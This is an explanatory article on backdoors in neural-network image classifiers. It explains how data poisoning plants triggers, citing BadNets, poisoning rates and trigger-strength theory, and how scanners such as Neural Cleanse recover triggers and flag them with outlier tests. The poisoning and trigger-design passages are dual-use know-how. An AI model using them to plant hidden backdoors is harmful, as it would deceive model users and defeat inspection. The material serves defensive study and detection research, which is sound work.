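# Decision-boundary shortcuts and the detection of backdoors in neural networks

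## What are a backdoor, a trigger and a decision boundary?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or change that an attacker chose in advance. For example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify everyone correctly except people wearing a certain pair of glasses, whom it identifies as the head of the company. Some researchers call a backdoor a Trojan. The attack was first demonstrated on image classifiers in 2017, and images are still the easiest examples to understand.

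Many backdoor detectors rely on the geometry of how a classifier divides up its inputs. When a network learns a trigger, it often also learns a shortcut, a small change that moves many kinds of input into one class. A detector can look for this shortcut without knowing the trigger.

### How a classifier divides its inputs

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents the image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. Because it does this for any point, it divides the space into regions, each with its own label.

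A decision boundary is the surface in input space where a classifier's prediction changes from one class to another. Suppose a classifier sorts lemons from limes using two measurements, length and yellowness. Each fruit is a point on a plot, with the lemons mostly towards one corner and the limes towards the other. Training amounts to drawing a line between them. The classifier predicts "lemon" on one side of the line and "lime" on the other, so the line is its decision boundary. A neural network's boundary can have a complicated shape, and nobody can draw it in 784 dimensions, but it separates the classes in the same way.

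The margin measures how confident a prediction is. It is the model's score for one class minus its highest score for any other class. If a fruit scores 3.0 for lemon and 1.2 for lime, its margin is 1.8 for lemon and −1.8 for lime. A fruit exactly on the boundary has a margin of zero. Textbooks also use "margin" for the distance from a point to the boundary. A large gap in scores does not guarantee a large distance, because the scores may change slowly in most directions but very fast in one. A small change in that direction can then move a confidently classified image into another class.

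A neural network computes its scores in stages. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write one stage, or layer, as

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_{i−1} is the list of values from the previous layer, w_i and b_i are the weights and biases, which are numbers that training adjusts, and φ is a simple non-linear function. The values in the inner layers are called latent features, and the last layer makes the prediction from them. In an image network, the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into shapes. The last layer usually takes weighted sums of the latent features, so a boundary that curves through pixel space is made of flat pieces in the space of latent features.

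### Planting a backdoor by poisoning the data

The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds doctored examples to the training data. Gu and colleagues did this with 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made copies of stop-sign images with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted on the sign, and labelled these copies "speed limit". Then they trained a standard network on the originals and the copies together, without changing its architecture.

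The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images, those without the trigger, was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The misclassification rate was slightly higher when the trigger was a picture of a bomb (94.2%) or a flower (93.7%). The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

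A sticker might confuse any network simply by covering part of the sign. In one variant of the attack, Gu and colleagues gave triggered signs of every class a random wrong label. The yellow square cut the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. The sticker itself therefore causes some of the drop in the backdoored network's accuracy, but the training causes most of it.

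Their experiments on handwritten digits used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A user who tests such a model on ordinary held-out images won't detect the backdoor, because none of those images has the pixel.

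In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the attack on four tasks to test a detector. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image (nearer 2% for the digits). Poisoned images made up 10 to 20% of the training data. They measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the class the attacker chose (the target label).

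| Task | Classes | Trigger and image size (pixels) | Attack success rate | Accuracy, backdoored model | Accuracy, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 4×4 in 28×28 | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 4×4 in 32×32 | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 5×5 in 55×47 | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 24×24 in 224×224 | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |

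The largest loss of accuracy, 2.62 points, came in the task with the fewest training images. An outsider without a clean version of the model for comparison could hardly notice a loss of that size.

Wang and colleagues poisoned 10 to 20% of the data to make the attack strong, but attackers can succeed with much less. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on face recognition, with a pair of glasses as the trigger, in which 50 poisoned samples in a training set of 600,000 were enough. Rates as low as 0.005% have worked in other settings, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI research programme on backdoor detection. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, launched TrojAI in 2019.

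Li and colleagues also put the attack into symbols. Let F be a clean model, one trained without a planted backdoor, and G its backdoored counterpart. Ideally G(x) = F(x) for every input x without the trigger, and G(x) = R for every input with it, where R is the result the attacker wants. Stamping a trigger on an image is the operation

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The mask m is 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, p holds the trigger's colours, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The original picture is unchanged where the mask is 0. The real backdoors in the table come close to the ideal in both respects but don't reach it.

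An attacker can use a colour filter over the whole picture as a trigger, like the filters in photo apps, or a trigger that works only on inputs of one class. The TrojAI team built models with both kinds of trigger, as well as models whose trigger worked only in a certain colour or at a certain place in the image. Such triggers are a problem for any detector that assumes a small patch with the same effect everywhere.

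### Backdoors, adversarial examples and universal perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for the eye to notice, to make an untampered model misclassify it. Attackers usually compute the alteration for one particular image. Wang and colleagues contrast such an alteration, which they say has no effect when added to other images, with a backdoor trigger, which makes the model assign the target label to arbitrary images.

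That contrast holds for alterations made to order. It is much weaker for a universal perturbation, one fixed change that alters the prediction for most inputs to which it is added. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a vector v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition keeps the vector v small, with its size at most ξ. The second requires that adding v changes the predicted label k for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images x. The algorithm for finding v goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would take the image to the decision boundary, adds it to v, and shrinks v if its size exceeds ξ.

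They did this for six well-known networks that nobody had tampered with, using 10,000 images and changing no pixel value by more than 10, on a scale where the brightest values are around 250. On 50,000 images not used in the search, the perturbations changed the label in 78 to 94% of cases. When the researchers recorded how the labels changed in one of the networks, they found that most classes changed to one of a few dominant labels, although the search had not targeted any label. They suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

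A single small change, called a universal perturbation, can move most images into other classes in an untouched model, many of them into the same few classes. This is much like a backdoor. A typical trigger changes a few pixels a lot, while a universal perturbation changes all of them a little, but triggers don't have to be made that way, and researchers have used adversarial perturbations as triggers. The main difference is that an attacker trained the backdoor into the model, whereas the universal perturbation arose without one. A defender who receives only the finished model cannot see how it was trained. Reese and colleagues write that the two behave very similarly, and the TrojAI team tried to keep them distinct by making its test models as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could. Even so, some clean models had natural backdoors, which are small trigger-like changes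 that work although nobody planted them.

### What the defender has to work with

Gu and colleagues described how a user could get a backdoored network by paying an outside firm to train one, or by downloading a trained one and adapting it to a new task. Adapting the network may not remove the backdoor. When they retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the old trigger.

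In both cases the defender has a finished model from someone else. They can run it on any input and inspect its weights, and they have a few correctly labelled clean inputs. They don't have the training data, which they could have searched for odd yellow squares, and they don't know the trigger. TrojAI concentrated on this situation because many organisations get their models from vendors and public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained. Some detectors built for this situation also learn from a collection of other models already known to be clean or backdoored, which few buyers would have. TrojAI supplied such collections and made them smaller over time, in some late rounds down to one model of each kind.

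Guessing the trigger by trial and error is impractical. A 4-by-4 square of pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, can be filled in 2^128 ways, or about 3 × 10^38, and the square's position in the image is also unknown.

Judging a model is also a different task from judging an input. An input filter runs while the model is in use and tries to block inputs that carry a trigger. STRIP, an early example, blends each incoming image with other images and checks whether the predicted label changes. A trigger tends to override whatever it is mixed with, so a label that stays the same through all the blending is suspicious. Such a filter has access to the trigger, but only once the attack has begun. A detector that judges the model runs before deployment and has to work without any triggered inputs. A false alarm from a filter means one rejected image, while a false alarm about a model may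 lead its buyer to throw the whole model away.

### How to score a detector

A false positive is a clean model flagged as backdoored, and a false negative is a backdoored model that passes inspection. Some detectors also identify a suspected target class, and they can be wrong about the class even when they are right about the model. In the YouTube face model, which was backdoored, Wang and colleagues' method correctly flagged the infected label but also flagged 23 uninfected ones. Wang and colleagues saw little harm in the extra labels, since these were unusually easy to reach and the user might want to know that. However, anyone trying to work out what the attacker intended would have 24 candidates to consider.

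Most detectors give each model a score, and the user decides how high it must be to flag the model as backdoored. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the ROC-AUC. This is the area under a curve that shows, for every threshold, the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and the detector ranks all of them correctly except 0.4 and 0.5, so its ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

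TrojAI first used a different measure, cross-entropy, which treats the detector's output as a probability and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors often identified which models had backdoors but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Teams spent much of their time adjusting these probabilities, for instance by clipping them to keep them away from 0 and 1. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on how well a detector separates models with backdoors from clean ones. ROC-AUC does not set a threshold, so a detector that ranks models well can still raise false alarms about many clean ones if its user chooses the threshold badly.

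## Why does learning a trigger create a shortcut across the decision boundary?

In the standard attack, every training image that carries the trigger has the target label, whatever else it shows. To fit those labels, the network has to place its decision boundary between a clean image and the same image with the trigger added, which differ in only a few pixels. The boundary of the target class therefore ends up close to images of every other class. Wang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 97% or more, so this also holds for most images outside the training data.

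In *Neural Cleanse* they turned this picture into an argument with two steps. If a trigger sends every input to the target label, then the smallest change that does so is no larger than the trigger. That change is also much smaller than the smallest change that would send every input to any other label. Let δ_i be the size of the smallest single change that moves all inputs into class i, t the target label and |T| the size of the trigger. The argument is then

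δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every other class i

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor. The right-hand one is an assumption about how large triggers are and how far apart clean classes lie, and only experiments can support it.

### The trigger sets an upper limit

The trigger is one of the changes that send every input to the target label, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. This is true of any classifier with such a trigger, whether or not it is a neural network.

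The limit applies to every class only if the trigger works on inputs of every class. If the trigger works only on stop signs, it limits only the size of the smallest change that turns stop signs into the target class, and a detector has to compare pairs of classes to find it. Similarly, a trigger that works on 97% of images sets an upper limit only on the smallest change that works on 97% of images. The limit also depends on how size is measured. Wang and colleagues count the pixels a trigger replaces. A colour filter replaces every pixel, so the upper limit is the whole image, which is too large to be useful.

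Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with three classes, A, B and C, arranged in that order along a line. In the clean model, an image of class C has to cross all of B to reach A. The trigger in effect adds a second dimension at right angles to the line. Clean images have a low value in this dimension, and a short step along it leads into A from either B or C.

### A toy example

Suppose a clean image of class B scores 4 points lower for A than for B, and changing an ordinary pixel narrows this gap by at most 0.1 points. Changing 40 pixels can at best produce a tie, so at least 41 must change before the network classifies the image as A.

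Now suppose an attacker has trained the model on images with a trigger of four pixels in one corner, which are blank in all clean images. Each trigger pixel closes 1.5 points of the gap. If n is the number of ordinary pixels changed, each with full effect, and k the number of trigger pixels filled in, A's score minus B's is

−4 + 0.1n + 1.5k

Changing two trigger pixels leaves B ahead by 1 point. Changing three shifts the margin by 4.5 points and puts A ahead, so the shortcut takes three pixels, while the ordinary route takes 41. If a label has no trigger, an input can reach it only by the ordinary route.

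Predictions on clean images don't change, because k is zero in them, which makes the last term zero however much weight the model gives to the trigger pixels.

Three trigger pixels are enough to switch this image to A, one fewer than the attacker planted. The trigger is stronger than this image needs because training keeps strengthening it after A draws level with B. With two classes, the usual training loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the label given in training. The loss is 0.69 at a tie and 0.13 at a margin of 2, which this image reaches with all four trigger pixels. Some images need the extra strength. If A starts 5.5 points behind, the switch takes all four trigger pixels, or 56 ordinary ones. The same trigger has to work on every image, so it must be strong enough for the hardest of them.

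Wang and colleagues found the same surplus in real models when they used optimisation to search for the smallest working trigger. The sizes below are in pixels, and can be fractions because the search allows partly transparent pixels.

| Model | Planted trigger | Smallest trigger found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.79 |
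| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 |

Wang and colleagues give two explanations for why the recovered triggers differ from the planted ones in the first four models. The network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the search drops pixels the backdoor doesn't need. The last two models were made with Trojan Attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons as strongly as possible. In these models, the recovered trigger was less than a sixth the size of the planted one, was in a different part of the image and looked different. Wang and colleagues think that tuning those neurons also affected others, so that a wider range of triggers worked. A model's shortcut can therefore respond to patterns other than the one the attacker chose.

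### Are the other labels really further away?

The definition of a backdoor doesn't specify how hard it is to reach the other labels. If the trigger in the toy example had consisted of 60 pixels that each closed the gap by 0.1, it would have worked just as well, but A would have been no easier to reach than before. Wang and colleagues expect triggers to be small because attackers want to avoid notice, which is a reasonable guess about attackers rather than a property of neural networks.

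Experiments mostly support this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that the target label had the smallest trigger of any label in all six of their backdoored models. They also planted separate triggers for up to 13 of the 43 traffic-sign classes. Every class with a trigger still took a smaller change to reach than any class without one, but with 13 such classes, there were too many to stand out as outliers.

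The pattern no longer held when they made the trigger larger. In the traffic-sign model, they enlarged the white square from 4×4 pixels to 16×16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14×14, or about 19% of the image, the trigger they recovered for the target label was about as large as those for ordinary labels. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a single change that moves everything into one class tends to be larger when there are more classes. The face model, with 1,283 classes, fits this explanation. The traffic-sign and digit models fit it less well, because their limits are nearly the same although they have 43 and 10 classes respectively.

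The assumption can also fail when a clean class is unusually close. The dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in untampered networks may be examples.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about latent features instead of pixels in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. They reason that backdoor training shifts the target class's boundary towards the clean data, so the smallest change in latent features that moves clean data into that class tends to be smaller than for other classes. They add that the trigger must cause only a small change in the latent features, because attackers keep it small in the image. This does not follow, because a network's layers can amplify a small input change, just as each trigger pixel in the toy example has fifteen times the effect of an ordinary one. Whether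 the target class is also the easiest to reach in latent features is a separate question that has to be tested by measurement.

### Why training finds the shortcut so readily

In the poisoned part of the training data, the trigger predicts the label perfectly. The images that carry it come from different classes and have little else in common. A network could in principle memorise each poisoned image separately, but one pattern that always looks the same is much simpler to learn. Ordinary classes have no pattern this consistent. Dogs, for instance, come in many breeds and poses, and some photographs of them are hard to recognise.

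Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how much faster a network learns triggered examples than clean ones. They used nine attacks, one at a time, to poison 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked the average loss on clean and triggered examples separately. For all nine attacks, the loss on triggered examples fell much faster during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks were two that work through the network's latent features and one that overlays a faint wave pattern on the image. The loss on triggered examples generally fell faster for attacks with higher success rates, and it also fell faster when more of the data was poisoned.

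Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can hardly avoid using a trigger that the network learns quickly, because a trigger learned slowly would need more poisoned data or would work less often. They mention an earlier study with the opposite result, in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training, but note that it covered only simple attacks with a patch as the trigger, like those of Gu and colleagues. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the nine attacks Li and colleagues tested included one of this kind, and its loss also fell quickly.

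They also built a defense on this finding, and its success gives the finding some further support. Early in training, whenever the loss on an example dropped below 0.5, the defense pushed it back up. Triggered examples tended to fall below 0.5 anyway because the network learned them so fast. The defense then set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trained the network to get them wrong. The resulting models were about as accurate as models trained on clean data, and attacks on them succeeded about as often as random guessing would. Setting aside 1% was enough even when half the data was poisoned. Deleting low-loss examples did not work, because some triggered examples kept a high loss, a few dozen of them could be enough for a strong attack, and many clean examples also had a low loss after about 20 epochs.

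A network that learns the trigger first doesn't necessarily ignore the rest of the picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, estimated how much information a network's last hidden layer holds about its input. Their measure is mutual information, which for an input X and latent features T is

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ]

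The mutual information between the input and the latent features is zero if the features reveal nothing about the input. In a network with a patch backdoor, it was higher for the target class than for the others throughout training, and the triggered images accounted for the whole difference. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network encoding both the trigger, which acts as a shortcut to the target label, and the original content of the image.

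This matches the toy example, where the trigger pixels add to a score that the ordinary pixels still partly determine. The measurement is indirect, though, because the mutual information stays constant during training in an ordinary network without random noise. Liu and colleagues therefore had to add noise inside the network and use a second network to estimate the value. They interpret the higher number as a sign that the network encodes both things at once, but other explanations are possible.

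### Spare capacity

A network can learn a trigger without losing accuracy only if it has spare capacity. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, formalised this for problems with two classes. They define the memorisation capacity of a learning problem as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a classifier can give arbitrary labels while still classifying real data correctly. The classifier must come from the family available to the learner, such as all linear classifiers. They prove that a backdoor attack is possible if this capacity is at least one for the inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, and impossible if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k different triggers at once.

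The main example is a linear classifier whose inputs have d dimensions, while the clean data vary in only s of them. The capacity is then at least d − s. If images have 784 pixels but clean images vary in only 700 independent directions, at least 84 directions are free. An attacker can use any of them as a trigger, because the classifier's weight on that direction has no effect on clean data. The blank corner pixels in the toy example are free directions. The attacker may not need to know which directions are free. When d is large enough compared with s, a randomly chosen direction lies mostly outside those in which the clean data vary, and it works as a trigger with high probability.

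The number of poisoned examples the attack needs does not depend on the number of clean examples, so poisoned examples can be a tiny fraction of a large enough training set.

At the other extreme, Manoj and Blum describe a linear problem with no spare capacity. The clean data fill a solid region that extends in every direction of the input space, so any change to the classifier alters some clean predictions. A more flexible family of classifiers can still have spare capacity when the data fill the whole space. For example, on the line from 0 to 1, if the correct labels switch s times and the learner allows up to d switches, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

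Nobody can calculate the memorisation capacity of a large neural network in this way, but experiments suggest that it is substantial. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested could hold a separate trigger for every label without losing accuracy. The exception was the YouTube face model, whose average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than about 200 of its 1,283 labels had triggers.

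Spare capacity explains why a backdoor reduces accuracy so little, but it doesn't explain why the route into the target class is short, because Manoj and Blum's general result allows triggers of any size as long as they leave the true label unchanged. Their separate theorem about linear classifiers does consider trigger size. Let γ be the greatest distance that such a classifier can keep between its boundary and all the clean data. If the trigger moves each input by at most γ and there are enough poisoned examples, no classifier that keeps this distance can fit the whole training set. This is because a clean image and its triggered copy are at most γ apart and have opposite labels, so a boundary between them cannot be γ away from both. A learner that fits the poisoned labels must therefore let the boundary come closer to the data.

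### How strong does the trigger have to be?

Attackers can choose between poisoning more data and using a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out this trade-off exactly for a very simple model. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in the direction v of the trigger, and gives them the other label. The model is a single neuron,

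f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and the sign of f determines the class. Without the squared term this is a linear classifier. The squared term lets the neuron develop a feature of its own, which responds to the input's position along the direction u.

In the linear version, the weights tilt towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input lies a distance α along that direction, so the trigger's effect on the score is proportional to πα². To get the same effect with a hundredth of the poisoned data, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong. When the neuron can learn a feature, u lines up with the trigger and the squared term becomes a trigger detector. The effect is then proportional to πα⁴, so with a hundredth of the poisoned data the attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both versions, the loss of clean accuracy is of order π², which is negligible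 when π is small.

The direction of the trigger also matters. For a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the strength that the linear version requires is

α = (1/T) √(e/π), with T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where e depends on the success rate the attacker wants and Σ describes how much the clean data vary in each direction. T is large when the clean data hardly vary along v, so a trigger in such a direction can be weak. (Seddik and Seddik's own description of T has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) Pixels that are nearly always blank are again the attacker's best choice.

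These formulas assume that u already points in the ideal direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained the whole neuron, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. They also trained a neural network on artificial data and on three standard image datasets. At every level of poisoning, the trigger could be weaker when the network learned its own features than when those features were frozen, so feature learning seems to let attackers use weaker triggers. However, the theory covers only two classes, so it cannot show that the target label is closer than the other labels in a model with many classes.

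### Shortcuts planted on purpose

If a backdoor is a shortcut, any search for a small change that leads to the target label should tend to find it, even if the searcher doesn't know the backdoor exists. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, though their aim was to protect models against adversarial examples. They planted their own backdoors, which they called trapdoors, in the models. They hoped that an attacker looking for a small change that would move an image into a given class would find the trapdoor before any natural weakness.

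The model's owner chooses a faint pattern for each label that needs protection and trains the model to give that label to any image with the pattern. The owner then records the average latent features of images with the pattern. When the model is in use, a filter compares each incoming image's latent features with this record and raises an alarm if they are too similar.

Shan and colleagues trained such models for handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photographs and faces. They attacked the models with six standard methods for making adversarial examples, including one that doesn't use the model's gradients. None of the methods used any information about the trapdoors. The adversarial examples followed the trapdoors at least 94% of the time, and the filter caught more than 94% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of normal images.

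This is good evidence for the shortcut because the attacks tended to end up at the planted change, even though they only look for a change that works on one particular image. Shan and colleagues suggest that a trapdoor creates a wide dip in the loss for its label, which an optimisation method easily falls into. They do not prove that a search will always end there, and they judged whether it had by the similarity of latent features, not by comparing the altered pixels with the planted pattern. The experiment is separate from the work on *Neural Cleanse*, but four people worked on both. The defence was only a partial success, as an outside collaborator later helped the team design attacks that weakened it.

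## How does a scanner find the shortcut with only clean inputs?

In the trapdoor experiments, searches for a change to one image tended to end up at a planted backdoor. A scanner can make this more likely by searching for a single change that works on many clean images at once. Trigger inversion does this by using optimisation to look for the smallest change that sends clean inputs to a given class. The best-known version, *Neural Cleanse* by Wang and colleagues, runs the search for every class and then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest.

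### Searching for a trigger, one label at a time

The search uses the stamping operation T(x) from earlier, with mask m and colours p, but each mask value can now be anything between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 mixes 30% of the trigger's colour with 70% of the original. A small change in the mask then causes a small change in the model's output, which lets the scanner improve the trigger in small steps. The size of a trigger, written |m|, is the sum of its mask values. Sixteen opaque pixels and 32 half-transparent pixels both have a size of 16.

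To test whether label t might be the target, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(T(x))) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the model and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to t. It is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain of t, and 4.6 when the model gives t a probability of 1%. The term λ|m| is a penalty on size. Without it, the search could simply cover every image with a picture of class t, which would work on any model.

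The scanner starts with some mask and pattern, stamps them on a batch of clean images and runs the images through the model. It then calculates how a slight change in each mask value and each colour would affect the total, and adjusts each one slightly to lower the total. It repeats this with further batches until the trigger stops improving. This is the same procedure that trains a network, except that it adjusts the trigger instead of the network's weights.

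λ controls the trade-off between the mask's size and the trigger's success rate. If λ is too low, the mask stays larger than it needs to be, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to t. This makes the sizes comparable, because a trigger that worked on only half the images could be much smaller. They report that detection doesn't depend much on the exact percentage.

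Because every search has to meet the same condition, the success rate of a recovered trigger is almost no help in telling whether a model has a backdoor. Any evidence has to come from the size of the mask. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) shows how similar the success rates can be in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after it has been tuned for specific classification tasks. Neural Cleanse produced triggers with a high success rate for every class in both clean and backdoored versions, and the rate for the backdoored class was within one percentage point of the others.

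The target label is unknown, so the scanner repeats the search for every label. A model with ten labels yields ten triggers and ten mask sizes. If the trigger might work only on inputs of one class, the scanner has to search every pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches for ten labels and 1,806 for 43. Wang and colleagues planted one backdoor of this type in a digit-recognition model and found it by comparing pairs.

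### The outlier test

Suppose the ten searches give these mask sizes, in order:

12, 58, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 74, 80

The median is 65.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The distances from it are 53.5, 7.5, 5.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 8.5 and 14.5. The median of these distances is 5. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation, or MAD, and it measures how far a typical value lies from the middle. The anomaly index of a label with mask size s is

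|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The first label's index is 53.5 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 7.2. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so they would flag this one. The label with the largest mask has an index of 1.96, but they would ignore that label even if its index were above 2, because a large mask means the label is hard to reach.

The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. An index of 2 then means two standard deviations from the median, and only about 5% of values on a bell curve are further out. The mean and standard deviation would work less well here because the outlier affects them both, while the median and MAD hardly change when one value is extreme. In the example, the mean is 61.5 and the standard deviation is 17.6, which would put the first label only 2.8 standard deviations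 from the mean.

### Too few labels, or too many backdoors

The outlier test cannot work with two labels. If the mask sizes are 12 and 70, the median is 41 and both sizes are 29 away from it. The MAD is therefore also 29, and both labels have an index of 29 / (1.4826 × 29), or about 0.67. Any two different sizes give the same index because both are equally far from the median, so the index never reaches 2, however small the trigger for one of the labels is.

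With three labels, the test can flag a backdoor, but it is erratic. For example, sizes of 50, 60 and 62 have a median of 60 and a MAD of 2, so the smallest has an index of 3.4 although it is only slightly smaller than the others. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, point out that such tests need enough uninfected classes to establish what is normal. Many practical classifiers have only two classes, such as those used to predict whether a review is positive or a patient has a disease.

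The test also fails if too many labels have backdoors. In the ten-label example, suppose the labels with the next-smallest masks also get backdoors, which reduces their masks to 13, 14, 15 and so on. The first label's index changes as follows.

| Labels with backdoors | Median | MAD | Index of the first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 65.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
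| 5 | 41 | 27.5 | 0.7 |

The unusual values first increase the MAD and then shift the median towards them. Once half the labels have backdoors, small masks are no longer unusual. In real models the test can fail with fewer infected labels. Wang and colleagues found detection very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels were infected. They could detect up to 3 infected labels out of 10 for digits, 24 out of 65 for the public figures and 375 out of 1,283 for the YouTube faces. The individual searches still recovered the correct triggers in the traffic-sign models, so a person could have recognised them by looking.

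*UMD* (2023) reduces this problem by first selecting the class pairs most likely to have a backdoor. It then calculates the median and MAD from the other pairs and tests the selected pairs against these values, so that the backdoors don't distort the baseline.

Xiang and colleagues detect backdoors without comparing labels. For each clean image, they search for the smallest change that alters its label, then add that change to other images of the same class. Their statistic, expected transferability, is the average share of those other images whose labels also change. A change made for one image usually doesn't work on many others in a clean model, but if the model has a backdoor, the smallest change is likely to be the trigger or something close to it, which works on most of them.

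They flag a class if this share is more than one half, whatever the dataset. The threshold comes from considering two random images of the same class. Let M be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, with probability 1 − M − N, only one of the two changes works. The expected transferability is therefore

M + ½(1 − M − N) = ½ + ½(M − N)

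and it exceeds one half exactly when M is greater than N. In a clean model, N tends to be more than one half, so M must be smaller. Xiang and colleagues support this with experiments and with the observation that universal perturbations usually have to be much larger than perturbations made for one image. It is a regularity rather than a law, and a clean model with an unusually effective universal perturbation could break it.

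### How well did the first version work?

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on the six backdoored models described earlier and on clean versions of them. The label with the smallest mask had an anomaly index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. The test was small, and it included only five distinct clean models because the two Trojan Attack models came from the same original. The search used the models' training images, which a buyer would not normally have. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with half of the held-out test images instead, the index was again above 3 for the backdoored models and below 2 for the clean ones. The method also detected triggers made of randomly coloured pixels instead of a white square.

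In four of the six models, the method flagged only the infected label. It also flagged one uninfected label in Trojan Square and the 23 mentioned earlier in the YouTube face model. Such errors are more likely when a model has many labels. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, or about 29 of the YouTube model's 1,283 labels. That is close to 23, but the method flagged no labels in the clean YouTube model, so the bell curve does not describe that model's mask sizes well. A threshold of 2 therefore does not correspond to a fixed rate of false alarms, and its reliability has to be checked by experiment.

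The search took 14.6 seconds per label for the YouTube model on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. A complete scan of a more complicated model, such as one that recognizes 2,622 faces, could take up to 17 days. To shorten the scan, Wang and colleagues ran every search for only a few steps, then completed it for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and for another 100 chosen at random, which they used to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for the YouTube model to 1.3 hours and still found the infected label, with an index of 3.92 instead of 3.91. The number of wrongly flagged labels fell to nine.

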